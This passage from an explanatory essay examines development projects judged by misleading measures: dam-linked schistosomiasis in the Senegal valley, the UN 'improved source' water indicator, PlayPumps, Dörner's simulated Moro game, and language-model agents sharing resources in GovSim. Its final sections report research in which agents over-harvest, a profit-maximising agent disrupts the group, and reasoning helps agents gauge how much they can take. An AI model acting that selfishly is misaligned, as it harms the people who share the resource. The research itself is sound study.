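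In Richard-Toll *b* was 0.065, or growth of 16% a year, which is about eightfold over the 14 years. The district's population grew by an estimated 4.4% a year, which would not quite have doubled it. Malaria cases could therefore have multiplied several times without exceeding the trend. Better access to clinics and better records probably account for much of the trend, but if crowding or dust also made respiratory disease more common, the comparison would hide a real increase in malaria. Clinics also diagnosed malaria mainly from fever, without looking for the parasite in the blood.

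Diop and Jobin thought that a second rice crop had lengthened the malaria season in parts of the middle valley, and that flood control had reduced malaria and diarrhoea in others. Yearly totals for whole districts could easily hide such local effects. The records therefore rule out a malaria epidemic on the scale of the schistosomiasis outbreak, but not a moderate rise.

### The dam or the sugar cane?

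Commercial sugar growers began large-scale irrigation at Richard-Toll in the early 1980s, several years before the Diama Dam was complete. They diverted fresh floodwater into the Lac de Guiers and later released it onto about 10,000 hectares of cane. This kept seawater out of the lake and stabilised it, so the few snails living there could multiply and enter the canals. Sturrock and colleagues call the sugar scheme a foretaste of the dams' later effects on the river.

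Their snail counts also point to the canals. Between 1992 and 1995, technicians searched 24 sites every two weeks for snails shedding the intestinal worm. They found a geometric mean of 1.38 infected snails per search in the main canals and 0.15 in the river.

The timing fits the dam better than the sugar scheme, since the first case came soon after the dam opened. But it does not rule out the sugar scheme, because the snails needed time to spread and infected workers had to arrive. The canal snail surveys that Sturrock and colleagues cite were all done after the outbreak, so they cannot show how far the snails had spread before the dam.

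The sugar estates probably explain why the outbreak began at Richard-Toll and was so severe there, but they don't easily explain why the worm then became common along the Mauritanian bank, where the new reservoir had given snails a permanent habitat. Without the dam, Richard-Toll might well have had an outbreak anyway, but the disease would not have become established as easily throughout the lower valley. The dam also gave the estates a more reliable supply of water, so the two causes are not fully separate.

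### What the health assessments predicted

The OMVS and USAID commissioned health assessments before the dams were complete, and most were reassuring. The main environmental assessment, which Diop and Jobin date to 1978, concluded that the programme would not cause serious problems. A 1982 document for the OMVS stated that "the transmission of bilharzia should not be modified". According to Sow, consultants predicted in another report that health would improve because farmers would earn more.

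Diop and Jobin mention two reports, from 1980 and 1984, with warnings of serious problems with bilharzia and with Rift Valley fever, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. Rift Valley fever killed about 200 people in Mauritania in 1987, soon after the reservoirs began to fill. Sow describes only one warning about bilharzia, that the urinary form might spread. Diop and Jobin call the disease problems predictable, but Jobin had assessed the health risks of several projects in the basin, so he may have been inclined to think planners should have listened to people like him.

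By Sow's account, none of the three assessments he reviewed mentioned the intestinal form. No one had reported a locally acquired case in the area, and the urinary form was the one that spread after Ghana dammed the Volta in the 1960s. But available evidence could have improved the forecast. Ndir notes in *Situation des schistosomoses au Sénégal* that doctors had found intestinal schistosomiasis in other parts of Senegal by 1964. Surveyors had found the snail that transmits it near the Lac de Guiers. In Sudan's Gezira irrigation scheme, the share of children with the intestinal form had risen from about 5% in 1947 to about 80% in 1973.

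The warning was about urinary rather than intestinal schistosomiasis, but this mistake need not have mattered much. Latrines, piped water and weed-free canals would have helped against both forms, so a planner who took the warning seriously would have reduced the risk of the intestinal form too.

Planners did act on a warning at Foum Gleita, a smaller dam on a tributary in Mauritania. A 1974 health study predicted that malaria and bilharzia would become serious problems there and suggested changes to the design. Partly in response, the planners drastically simplified the scheme. In 1994, fewer than 5% of schoolchildren in the nearby town of Mbout had urinary schistosomiasis. The health study was only part of the reason. Workers also kept the canals clear of weeds by hand, and the reservoir's level happened to vary so much that snails could not settle along its edge.

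On the main river, Diop and Jobin suspect that the reassuring forecasts led officials to neglect precautions. Sow adds that the feasibility studies ranked the expected economic benefits above the health risks. The forecasts were a model error, but the OMVS also had little reason to check them, because its targets were set in hectares, gigawatt-hours and cubic metres per second, and none of these figures changed when a village was infected.

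### Treating people and removing snails

The main treatment is praziquantel, which kills the worms but does not prevent reinfection. Senegal's medical authorities began a regional control programme in 1994, six years after the first case. It treated schoolchildren and people who came to clinics, and included health education and work on sanitation and water supply.

In an early mass treatment in April 1994, local authorities gave praziquantel to people in three delta villages. Ernould, Ba and Sellin (1999), in *Increase of intestinal schistosomiasis after praziquantel treatment*, found more intestinal infection afterwards. One explanation is that the two species of worm compete inside the body, so killing the urinary worms made room for the intestinal ones. Sturrock and colleagues suggest instead that differences in the snails' habitats and seasons could explain the increase. At Richard-Toll,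 they found nearly 80% of the infected snails between May and August, so people treated in April could soon be reinfected. They recommend treating people between November and February, when infected snails are scarce.

Schistosomiasis remains common in the lower basin despite many rounds of drug treatment. *Schistosomiasis and water resources development in Africa*, a 2025 review, reports that the intestinal form has declined somewhat there, but that the urinary form has become dominant. When researchers treated schoolchildren in 16 villages in 2016 and tested them a year later, 65% had the urinary form and 17% the intestinal form.

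Chemicals that kill the snails are expensive and also kill fish, so Sturrock and colleagues would use them only in irrigation canals. Changing the water level might be cheaper. In 1994 the operators of the Manantali Dam lowered its reservoir by two metres in two months for reasons unrelated to snails, and this stranded most of the snails on the shore. Diop and Jobin proposed doing this deliberately at both dams. They thought it could be compatible with irrigation and power generation, but recommended field trials first.

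Other researchers have tried to bring back the prawns. *Nearly 400 million people are at higher risk of schistosomiasis* describes an experiment, published in 2015, in which disease ecologist Susanne Sokolow and her colleagues stocked prawns at one village's water-access point and compared it with a nearby village without them. Infected snails were 80% less common at the stocked site. After drug treatment, people in that village were reinfected less often and passed about half as many of the worm's eggs. The results are promising, but with only two villages, some other difference between them could have contributed. The dam still keeps prawns from reaching the estuary, so a hatchery near Saint-Louis raises them for release, according to Duff and colleagues.

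The evidence for removing water plants is stronger. In a trial published in *Nature* in 2023, Jason Rohr and others chose 8 of 16 villages at random and cleared the underwater plants from their water points. Schoolchildren in the other eight villages had a rate of intestinal schistosomiasis infection about one and a half times as high. The intestinal form is now the less common one, so the trial does not show how much clearing plants would reduce schistosomiasis overall. The cut plants also made cheap livestock feed and compost, which gives farmers a reason to keep clearing them as they grow back.

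## The global drinking-water target: counting pumps instead of safe water

In the 2000s the United Nations judged drinking water worldwide by the type of source, as UNICEF had done in Bangladesh. Governments had promised to halve the share of people without safe drinking water by 2015, and on 6 March 2012 WHO and UNICEF announced that the world had already done it. Eight days later, a team at the University of North Carolina estimated that a billion of the people counted as having safe water used sources contaminated with faeces.

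The danger of the target was that governments and donors would think they had nearly finished providing safe water. The target itself made nobody ill, unlike the tubewells and the Diama Dam.

### From "safe water" to an "improved source"

Governments first set a worldwide target for drinking water in the 1970s, when they promised it to everyone by 1990. *Quantifying Water and Sanitation in Development Cooperation* (Langford and Winkler, 2013) describes how they missed that date, moved it to 2000 and then settled for less. In the Millennium Declaration of 2000, world leaders aimed to halve the proportion of people "unable to reach or to afford safe drinking water" by 2015. This became one of the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's main targets for reducing poverty. The officials who turned the declaration into targets dropped affordability. One of them later explained that, with some exceptions,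 they had kept only what they could measure with robust data.

Bartram, Brocklehurst and colleagues (2014), in *Global Monitoring of Water Supply and Sanitation*, a history written partly by WHO and UNICEF staff, report that the target's drafters repeatedly added and removed the word "safe" before keeping it in the final version of 2006. But the indicator for the target was the proportion of households using an "improved source", defined by its type of construction. Piped water, public taps, tubewells, covered wells, protected springs and rainwater tanks all counted, because their design should keep faeces out. Open wells, rivers and ponds did not. The indicator also ignored distance, so a woman who walked for hours to a public tap was counted as having access to it.

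WHO and UNICEF tracked the indicator through their Joint Monitoring Programme, which used censuses and household surveys that other organisations had already paid for. Interviewers asked people where they got their drinking water but did not test the water.

To show that the unserved share had halved since 1990, the programme needed a figure for 1990, but nobody could go back and test the water from that year. Bain, Gundry and colleagues (2012) explain in *Accounting for water quality in monitoring access to safe drinking-water* that no international system collected water-quality data at that time. Countries tested for different substances by different methods, and their data had large gaps for small rural supplies. The paper calls the choice of indicator "perhaps inevitable".

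### What the tests found

In late 2004 and early 2005, WHO and UNICEF arranged for technicians in eight countries to test improved sources for faecal bacteria, arsenic, fluoride and nitrates. Reports on five of the countries came out in 2010, each based on about 1,500 sources. Bain and colleagues used these reports to recalculate how many people had safe water in 2008.

| Country | Piped supplies free of faecal bacteria | Boreholes | Protected dug wells | Fall in estimated access to safe water |
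|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 88% | 68% | 55% | 11 points |
| Jordan | 99.9% | not tested | not tested | slight |
| Nicaragua | 90% | 46% | 19% | 16 points |
| Nigeria | 77% | 94% | 56% | 15 points |
| Tajikistan | 89% | not tested | not tested | 7 points |

The last column also accounts for chemical contamination, but most of the fall is due to bacteria. In Nigeria alone, the correction raised the number of people without safe water by 22 million.

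WHO and UNICEF therefore had evidence of the problem when they announced success in 2012. According to PAHO's *Millennium Development Goal drinking water target met* (2012), more than two billion people had gained access to improved sources between 1990 and 2010. UNICEF Canada's *Millennium Development Goal met* reported that 89% of the world's population used them, one percentage point above the target. The monitoring programme warned that the indicator did not account for measured water quality, but the headline was that the world had met its target for safe water.

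Onda, LoBuglio and Bartram (2012) published the estimate eight days later in *Global Access to Safe Water*. They looked for national characteristics, such as income and rainfall, that predicted contamination in the five tested countries, and used these to estimate contamination elsewhere. They concluded that 1.8 billion people lacked safe water in 2010, compared with the official 783 million. They also estimated that 37% of people had lacked it in 1990, not 23%, and that the world was ten percentage points short of its target.

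Counting quality makes the target much harder to reach. Onda and colleagues assumed that each country's improved sources were as contaminated in 1990 as in 2010, and their world figures imply that about 18% were. The share of people with safe water is then

0.82 × (share using an improved source).

In 1990, 77% of people used an improved source, and 82% of those people had safe water. That means 63% of the population had safe water and 37% did not. Halving that 37% would mean supplying safe water to 81.5% of people. If the share of improved-source users with safe water stayed at 82%, 99.4% of the population would need an improved source. Governments could hardly have met the target by building more of the same sources without also making the water cleaner.

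The assumption of constant contamination is doubtful, since some evidence indicates that water quality improved over the period. The global estimate also rests on only five countries, and its published range, from 0.75 to 1.6 billion users of contaminated improved sources, leaves out some of the uncertainty. But a much larger body of data gave a similar result. Bain, Cronk and colleagues (2014) combined 345 studies covering 133,460 water samples in *Global assessment of exposure to faecal contamination through drinking water*. They estimated that 1.9 billion people used either an unimproved source or a contaminated improved one in 2012, with a range of 1.5 to 2.4 billion. Their model used the same national characteristics, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

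Both estimates could easily be too low. Most studies tested each source once, which misses contamination that comes and goes with the rains. They also mostly sampled water at the source, before people carried it home and stored it.

### In defence of a crude indicator

An improved source is much more likely to be clean than an unimproved one. *Fecal Contamination of Drinking-Water in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Bain, Cronk and colleagues, 2014) pooled studies that had tested both and found an odds ratio of 0.15 for contamination. If 80% of a district's open wells and ponds were contaminated, that ratio would imply that about 38% of its improved sources were too. This is a big improvement, but families using those sources would still be drinking contaminated water.

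The indicator was also cheap and meant roughly the same thing in every country. For some purposes it was accurate enough. Jordan had the highest coverage of improved sources among the five tested countries, followed by Nicaragua, Tajikistan, Nigeria and Ethiopia. Multiplying the coverage of each type of source by its test results leaves that order unchanged, so a donor looking for the country most in need would have chosen the same one with or without the tests.

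The indicator was less reliable for choosing between wells. *The Sustainable Development Goal on Water and Sanitation* (Weststrate, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2018) reviews 62 studies of the target. It cites a survey in rural Cambodia that compared open wells with wells fitted with rope pumps, which count as improved. About 32% of samples from the rope-pump wells failed the national standard, against 18% from the open wells. Replacing open wells with rope-pump wells there would have raised coverage but might have made the water worse.

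Inspecting how a source is built can reveal a risk that a single water sample misses. A well beside a latrine may pass a laboratory test on a dry day and fail after the first storm. In Jordan, nearly all piped supplies passed the bacterial test, but almost a quarter had at least three recognised hazards, such as broken pipes or interrupted service. The best monitoring would therefore combine inspections with laboratory tests.

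These are good arguments for using the indicator, but not for calling the result "safe". Even researchers who had no target to meet came to treat improved sources as safe in their models. The 2010 Global Burden of Disease study, a major source of statistics on what makes people ill, assumed that these sources posed no risk, and so it probably underestimated the diarrhoea caused by bad water. The mistaken belief here came from a convenient measure, whereas in Bangladesh a mistaken belief about groundwater had shaped the measure of safe water.

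### "Safely managed" water

The Sustainable Development Goals replaced the millennium goals in 2016 and used a stricter indicator for water. UNICEF's *Fast facts* (2025) defines "safely managed" drinking water as water from a source that is on the premises, available when needed and free from contamination. UNICEF reports that 2.1 billion people, about a quarter of the world's population, still lacked it in 2024, including 106 million who drank untreated water from rivers, ponds and other surface sources.

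The 2.1 billion figure is not comparable with the 783 million of 2010. Most of the increase comes from the new definition, under which even an uncontaminated village borehole fails the standard because people have to leave home to use it. Some of the 2.1 billion people therefore drink uncontaminated water.

In a 2024 study in *Science*, Esther Greenwood and colleagues estimated that 4.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries lacked safely managed drinking water in 2020, about twice the official figure. Official data were missing for more than half of the world's population, so the researchers filled the gaps with a model that combined household surveys, including water tests, with maps of local conditions. They found that faecal contamination was the main problem.

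The official method can also count too many people as served. If no survey has checked all three conditions in the same homes, the monitoring programme takes the lowest of the three percentages. Suppose 70% of homes have water on the premises, 70% have it when they need it and 70% have clean water. The official figure would be 70%, but if no home fails more than one condition, only 10% meet all three.

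### Did anyone game the target?

Until 2000, WHO and UNICEF relied on questionnaires that governments filled in, which gave ministries an opportunity to exaggerate. Ministries put rural water coverage in 1990 at 68%, while later estimates from household surveys put it at 62%. But ministries also reported urban coverage of only 85%, when the surveys found 95%. This pattern looks more like poor information than systematic cheating. Bartram and colleagues suggest that officials knew more about their own plans and the big utilities than about which pumps worked or what families and charities had built.

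The switch to household surveys removed the easiest way for a ministry to cheat, which was to raise its coverage by reporting pumps that did not exist. The figures now came from the people who would have used those pumps. Some people may have given interviewers the answer they thought was wanted, but they had little to gain from lying about a well.

The people who chose the definitions had a large influence on the result. *Does Global Progress on Sanitation Really Lag behind Water?* notes that a shared village tap met the benchmark for water, while a toilet shared with the neighbours did not count as adequate sanitation. In 2012 officials announced a success on water and a crisis in sanitation, but other reasonable definitions would have reversed the two. According to Bartram and colleagues, the world would have been on track for sanitation if shared toilets had counted, and badly off track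 for water if water quality had counted.

Little evidence suggests that anyone chose the definitions to get this result. Monitors had sorted water sources by type since the 1960s, long before the target existed. They lowered a country's coverage figure for poor water quality only in Bangladesh, where wells contained arsenic. The people running the indicator knew that it didn't measure water quality, and they had begun testing water before governments agreed on the final wording.

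The target could still have misdirected spending. A covered well counted for as much as a treated piped supply, so a government trying to raise its score had a reason to build whichever was cheaper. Weststrate and colleagues write that such goals influence national policies and donors' funding. But the Global Solutions Initiative attributes most of the global gain to China and India, and finds that access closely tracked economic development in most countries. Langford and Winkler are unsure whether the target of 2000 sped up progress or had little effect. If economic growth caused most of the gain, the target probably did not redirect much of the world's spending on water.

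### Broken pumps and the PlayPump

Counts of installed pumps also miss breakdowns, which are common. Tim Foster and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about one in four handpumps in sub-Saharan Africa was out of order at any given time, or roughly 175,000 pumps in 2015. Unlike a charity's count of the pumps it has installed, the global indicator partly accounted for breakdowns, since a family whose pump had broken could tell the interviewer that it now used a pond.

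The PlayPump, a well-known example, is a children's roundabout connected to a borehole pump. Children spinning the roundabout pump water into a 2,500-litre tank on a seven-metre tower, which supplies a tap below. Advertisements on the tank are supposed to pay for maintenance. Roundabout Outdoor, a South African advertising company, developed the system and won a World Bank award for it in 2000. In 2006 Laura Bush, then US First Lady, announced $16.4 million from the US government and private foundations to install more. The charity PlayPumps International planned to have 4,000 in ten African countries by 2010, supplying up to 10 million people.

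In August and September 2007, UNICEF staff and their partners visited PlayPumps in South Africa, Mozambique and Zambia. UNICEF's *An Evaluation of the PlayPump® Water System as an Appropriate Technology* (2007) found that when no children were around, adults, mainly women, had to turn the roundabout themselves. Some women in South Africa and Mozambique did not mind. In Mozambique, women were embarrassed when they were seen on the roundabout by strangers who did not know it pumped water. All the women interviewed in Zambia disliked using it, and at one site adults paid children to "play".

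The pump's makers advertised up to 1,400 litres an hour. People in Mozambique reported that filling the tank took about four hours of continuous turning, a rate of about 625 litres an hour. The plan to serve 10 million people implied 2,500 users for each pump. Ten hours of continuous turning a day would give each user 2.5 litres at the reported rate, barely enough to drink and none for cooking or washing, and 5.6 litres at the advertised rate.

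Repairs depended on users contacting Roundabout Outdoor in South Africa, which then sent a local team. About 60% of the communities visited in Mozambique said that the team came promptly. In Zambia, 63% of the communities and schools did not know whom to contact, a quarter of the pumps needed some repair, and one school had waited five months for someone to fix a tap. Three-quarters of the Zambian tanks carried no advertising, although advertising was meant to fund the repairs. (The Zambian percentages are all whole eighths, which suggests that the evaluators saw as few as eight sites there.)

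UNICEF also praised the machine for being robust, breaking down less often than ordinary handpumps, and giving children in villages with no playground somewhere to play. The evaluators recommended installing it only at schools and similar institutions, and only on boreholes that had never had another pump unless the users asked for it.

The Swiss development organisation Skat evaluated about 100 PlayPumps in the Maputo and Gaza provinces of Mozambique the following year. In *Evaluation of the PlayPumps installed in Mozambique*, Erpf and Obiols (2008) questioned whether children's play could provide enough energy for long. The children have to get a heavy wheel moving and then supply enough power to lift water from the borehole to the top of the tower.

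The PlayPump failed to meet its own goals, unlike the tubewells and the Diama Dam, which met theirs but then caused harm. Play did not reliably supply the water, advertising did not reliably lead to repairs, and the planned number of pumps could not have served the planned number of people. The project looked successful only when measured by the number of pumps installed.

That number may also have made the programme worse. PlayPumps International wanted at least 100 pumps in an area to keep each maintenance team busy. It put them on existing boreholes, often in place of a handpump, but some countries did not have 100 suitable boreholes close together. UNICEF warned that installers might use unsuitable sites to reach 100, or override the wishes of the users, as had already happened in Zambia. At 63% of the Zambian sites, people said nobody had properly consulted them and they preferred their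 old handpump.

A family that exchanged a working handpump for a PlayPump used an improved source before and after, so the global indicator would have shown no progress, although the charity would have counted one more pump. Each PlayPump cost about $14,000, enough to drill and equip several ordinary wells.

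## Simulated development projects run by people and by AI models

Nobody can rerun the 1950s in the Ferlo without deep wells to see how its herds would have fared. In a computer simulation, an experimenter can start the same region from the same conditions many times and change only the planner, the goal or a single decision. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues have run experiments of this kind since the 1970s. In some, volunteers manage a poor farming and herding region and can ruin it while trying to help.

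In his Berlin lecture *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*, Dörner (1983) playfully explained that most people who write to newspapers about politics think they could run things better themselves, so his group let them try. A participant reads about a place and its problems, asks questions and makes decisions. The experimenters enter the decisions in a computer, which calculates the consequences, and the participant decides again.

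One simulated project was set in Tanaland, an invented African village. According to *The Logic of Failure*, a 2011 blog post about Dörner's book of the same name, a game could end with the cattle starving, the groundwater running out or the population outgrowing its food. Players could ask for data that would have warned them.

### Governing the Moros

*Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making* (Dörner and Güss, 2022) describes a game in which the participant plays a development worker helping the Moros, an invented tribe of about 500 semi-nomads. The Moros live on millet and cattle on the southern edge of the Sahel. The game covers 20 simulated years and takes up to two hours. The participant gets three pages of instructions, including a map, but the only goal given is to improve the Moros' living conditions.

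The program tracks 65 variables. Participants can ask for the values of 45 of them, including the number of cattle, the millet harvest, the groundwater level and how bad the tsetse flies are. Tsetse flies carry sleeping sickness, which kills cattle. The program allows 25 actions, such as drilling wells, opening a field hospital, buying fertiliser and trading cattle, which participants have to think of without being given a list. They pay with borrowed money, so they also have to earn some, for example by selling surplus food.

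The participants who played the simulation alone were 58 German and 56 American students. Some of the 75 German and Austrian managers whom Dörner and Güss observed in training courses played it in teams.

The Moros, their cattle and their famine exist only in a computer program, but readers can easily mistake the results for history. *The logic of failure* (Dörner, 1990), a paper for a Royal Society meeting on human error in hazardous situations, opens with the tribe's catastrophe as if reporting a real event. The experiments provide evidence of what the participants asked, what they decided and when.

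### From new wells to bare pasture

One team read that the Moros had too little water and that tsetse flies were increasing. Without discussing goals or strategy, it drilled deep wells and hired a company to spray insecticide. The herd grew at first, but then the cattle ate all the grass and the vegetation could not recover.

Dörner and Güss also mention falling groundwater as a cause of disaster. A typical collapse therefore goes like this:

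1. Wells supply more water and spraying keeps the flies down, so fewer cattle die.
2. The herd grows for several years. The Moros have more to eat, and the player can sell cattle to repay the loan.
3. The cattle eat grass faster than it grows back. Meanwhile the wells lower the groundwater.
4. The pasture or the water gives out, the cattle die, and the Moros go hungry.

The trouble builds slowly. If a herd grew by 10% a year, a player who checked after three years would find a third more cattle and perhaps no shortage of grass. The herd would double in about seven years, before the game was half over. In the Sahel, boreholes let real herds outgrow their pasture in much the same way.

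The experimenters judge the result by how many Moros and cattle are alive, how much pasture is left and how much money the player has. A player who tracked only the number of cattle would be using a misspecified measure, because that number is highest just before the pasture fails.

### Mistakes made by the teams

Dörner and Güss list 24 types of error seen in the Moro game and two other games, one about running a chocolate company and one about fighting forest fires. They sort the errors into six steps: noticing a problem, setting a goal, gathering information, predicting, acting and checking the result. Five of the Moro cases show how errors can arise at almost any step.

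| Step | What the team did | What it overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a goal | Dropped the idea of adding pasture because there was enough | The herd could grow |
| Gathering information | Stopped spraying because the number of flies had barely changed | Spraying was keeping the number steady |
| Predicting | Sold all but 1,000 cattle | Disease, the age of the herd and a growing tribe |
| Acting | Drilled wells and sprayed at once | The extra cattle would need grass |
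| Checking the result | Persuaded the Moros to eat less beef and moved on | The campaign had worked, so it could have sold more cattle |

The team that sold its cattle had assumed that a herd grows by 25% a year. At that rate, 600 cattle would replace the 150 that the Moros slaughtered each year, so 1,000 seemed more than enough. But the Moros needed about 2,800, and the team had to spend heavily to buy cattle back. If slaughter had stayed at 150 a year, a requirement of 2,800 would mean that the herd grew by only about 5% a year. The error was in the team's model, and changing the goal would not have corrected it.

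The team that stopped spraying had counted about 30,000 of what it called hives of flies one year and 30,500 the next, and concluded that the insecticide was useless. Its data were good, but it should have compared them with a year without spraying, which it could do only after it stopped. The flies then multiplied, with catastrophic results for the cattle. In a real district, nobody could be sure that the flies would not have multiplied anyway. In a simulation, an experimenter can check by rerunning the same years with the spraying left on.

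Acting too slowly was also a danger. Some groups with three hours to play spent the first 90 minutes collecting information before they decided anything, which left them few chances to learn from results.

Dörner and Güss think most of the errors come from a wish to feel competent. A planner who feels overwhelmed may turn to tables that are easy to fill in, or do something bold just to be doing something. They think this wish matters more than any limit on people's ability to reason. That is plausible in some cases, such as the team that shut out bad news about its own advertising. But the researchers inferred the motives from watching people play, and the 1,000-cattle mistake can be explained simply as leaving things out of a sum. Dörner himself stressed in 1983 how little new information people can handle at once.

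### What the better players did

The most detailed comparison of good and bad players comes from another simulation, in which people acted as mayor of Lohhausen, a small German town, for ten simulated years. Dörner found that successful mayors were better at turning a vague goal into a precise one. He pointed out that vague goals tend to be comparatives, such as making a housing estate "more homely". Someone who sets such a goal does not yet know exactly what they want. Successful mayors also kept to a fairly steady set of priorities, while unsuccessful ones acted like a repair service, tackling whichever problem was most obvious and dropping it as soon as a worse one appeared.

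Both groups asked similar questions at the start. Later the good players asked fewer but more detailed questions, and often repeated the answer in their own words. They also thought more about their own methods. They made more decisions, backed each main measure with several supporting ones, and tended to save their decisions for the end of a session.

The worst players were more prone to aggression and to avoiding the problem. Across Dörner's simulations, some people threatened factory workers with execution for "sabotage" when output fell. Others developed headaches or forgot their appointments. One player responded to a simulated famine by saying that people would have to tighten their belts and suffer for their grandchildren. Dörner reported that neither intelligence nor a background in science or the humanities explained who did well.

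These findings probably apply to the Moros too, but Dörner compared only the most and least successful players, which makes the differences look larger than they would among ordinary players. The habits may also be partly a result of doing well, since it is easier to keep steady priorities when the town is not in trouble.

Culture may also matter. In *The Fate of the Moros*, Strohschneider and Güss (1999) gave students in Germany and India one of two versions of a simulation. The German students took a more active and controlling approach and made fewer strategic and tactical errors. The difference may be real, but researchers based in Germany had helped decide what the simulation would reward and what counted as an error.

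### How far to trust these experiments

Dörner and Güss argue that simulations avoid a weakness of studies of real disasters. Investigators who begin with a disaster search for the mistakes that led to it, and in hindsight the right choice seems obvious. In the laboratory, researchers record decisions before they know the outcome.

This is a real advantage, but it doesn't fully remove the problem. The researchers know how the program works, so unlike the participants, they can tell which decisions will lead to trouble. *notes on the logic of failure* (2016), a reader's notes on Dörner's book, complains that it is unclear how the experimenters decided what would follow from each action, which leaves them room to influence what succeeds. The reader also objects that the analysis came after the event, and suggests treating the town and country games as exploratory. To the reader, the book's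 other experiments, on controlling a simple system with clearly defined behaviour, seemed better controlled.

Anyone with the computer's log files and the program could check the results, which partly addresses this complaint. But in the original Moro game, the experimenter was the intermediary between the participant and the computer. If a participant suggested a measure the program could not handle, such as developing tourism or asking the UN for more money, the experimenter refused it and made up a plausible reason.

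Dörner and Güss also state that they did not measure which errors on their list are more common or who makes them, and they give one example of each. Their work is good evidence that intelligent people can make these mistakes, but we can't use it to estimate how often aid planners make them.

### Rewarding an agent for governing the Earth

An AI agent can also play this sort of game, but its goal has to be expressed as a number. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and learns to choose those that bring the most reward over time. *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues, 2019) describes such an agent managing two simplified models of the whole planet.

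The smaller model has three variables: carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. The agent can tax carbon, subsidise renewables, do both or do nothing. It has to keep carbon below 345 gigatonnes and output above $40 trillion a year. The larger model has seven variables, including population and temperature, and also lets the agent protect nature.

The agent found policies that reached a sustainable state in both models, including some that nobody had found before. The timing of carbon taxes and renewable subsidies was crucial. The models are far too simple to guide government policy, and Strnad and colleagues describe the larger one as a tool for qualitative understanding.

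Their remarks about the goal carry over more easily. They note that economic models of climate policy depend heavily on what the modeller chooses to maximise, and that maximising welfare may produce policies that are neither sustainable nor safe. So they looked for policies that stay within limits on both carbon and poverty. An agent rewarded only for output would have no reason to stop at the carbon limit, even if it understood the climate perfectly.

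The reward also has to say how much the future counts. The agent maximises

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …,

where *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If each step is a year and γ is 0.9, a harm 20 years away has only 12% of the weight of the same harm today. With that setting, an agent digging tubewells could know all about arsenic and still give little weight to cancers that appear two decades later.

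### Language models sharing a lake

Language models can take part in a simulation much as Dörner's volunteers did. For *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a natural resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, learn what the others caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses.

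Starting from a full lake, the agents can catch a total of 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, indefinitely. If each one takes 12 tons instead, the lake is empty in the third month, and each agent ends up with 32 tons rather than the 120 it would have caught over a year at 10 tons a month.

Two other versions have almost the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a common pasture, and in the other, factory owners decide how much to pollute a river. Piatti and colleagues ran each version five times with each of 15 models. These were the results for five of them:

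| Model | Runs lasting 12 months, out of 15 | Average survival, months | Average harvest per agent | Over-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 | 66.0 | 10.8% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 | 58.5 | 21.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 | 6.6 | 62.4 | 15.7% |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 | 36.3 | 47.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 20.0% |

The order of the top three is uncertain because their margins of error overlap, but they clearly did better than the weakest models. Groups of Llama-3-8B agents used up everything in the first month, gaining 20 units each.

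The over-use column shows how a proxy can mislead. Llama-3-8B scores less than half as much over-use as Qwen-110B, although its groups always collapsed immediately. The published formula counts a catch as over-use only if a single agent takes more than the whole group could safely take. Five agents who each took 20 tons would empty the lake in a month and score zero. Piatti and colleagues avoid relying on this measure by reporting several together.

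The researchers attribute most failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their actions. The instructions explained how the resource grew back, but the agents failed to reason from this information. An experiment supports this explanation. The resource lasted significantly longer when the researchers added a line telling each agent what would happen if everybody took as much as it planned to take. The line may also have made the agents think more about fairness, so it may not have worked only by changing their beliefs.

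The models did worse with the pasture and the river than with the fish, even though the numbers worked the same way. Piatti and colleagues suggest that fishing requires reasoning about one variable, while herding requires connecting sheep with grass. If so, a model that managed the fishery well could still do badly in the Moro simulation, where cattle, grass, water, flies and people all affect each other. The difference may instead be due to the models' training data including more about overfishing.

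Adding a single agent with a different goal also harmed the group. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others. The share of runs that lasted all 12 months fell from 53% to 33%, and the average harvest per agent nearly halved. In one of the runs that went well, the original agents persuaded the newcomer to take less. Overall, communication reduced over-use by 21%.

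### Newer tests, to September 2026

The GovSim scores come from 2024 models, so they are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. Researchers have since used GovSim and similar games mainly to find out what makes groups of agents succeed or fail, often with older or smaller models. For example, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* came out in August 2026 but tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, all well behind the strongest models of that month.

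Telling agents to be altruistic can harm their group in these games. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), researchers told language-model agents to be altruistic or selfish and let them punish one another. Some altruistic groups took too little from the common resource and starved. With more time to adapt, smaller models often survived longer when they started out selfish. The reasoning model deepseek-r1 survived significantly longer than the other models tested.

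However, *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably make agents cooperate, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even though they had nothing to lose by it. A likely explanation is that reasoning helps an agent see that the resource will run out, but an agent that cares only about its own share can also use it to work out how much it can get away with taking. The paper also calculates whether a single planner in charge of everything could have kept the resource going, which helps to separate bad decisions from situations that nobody could have saved.

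Letting agents govern themselves can help. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents propose rules and vote on them, and the program enforces the result. When there was enough for all five agents, self-government raised the share of groups in which everyone survived by 22.5 percentage points. The benefit disappeared when scarcity became fatal, as expected in the harshest setting, where the harvest could not feed all five whatever they decided. Stocking a treasury in advance helped somewhat, as did giving the models more time to reason.

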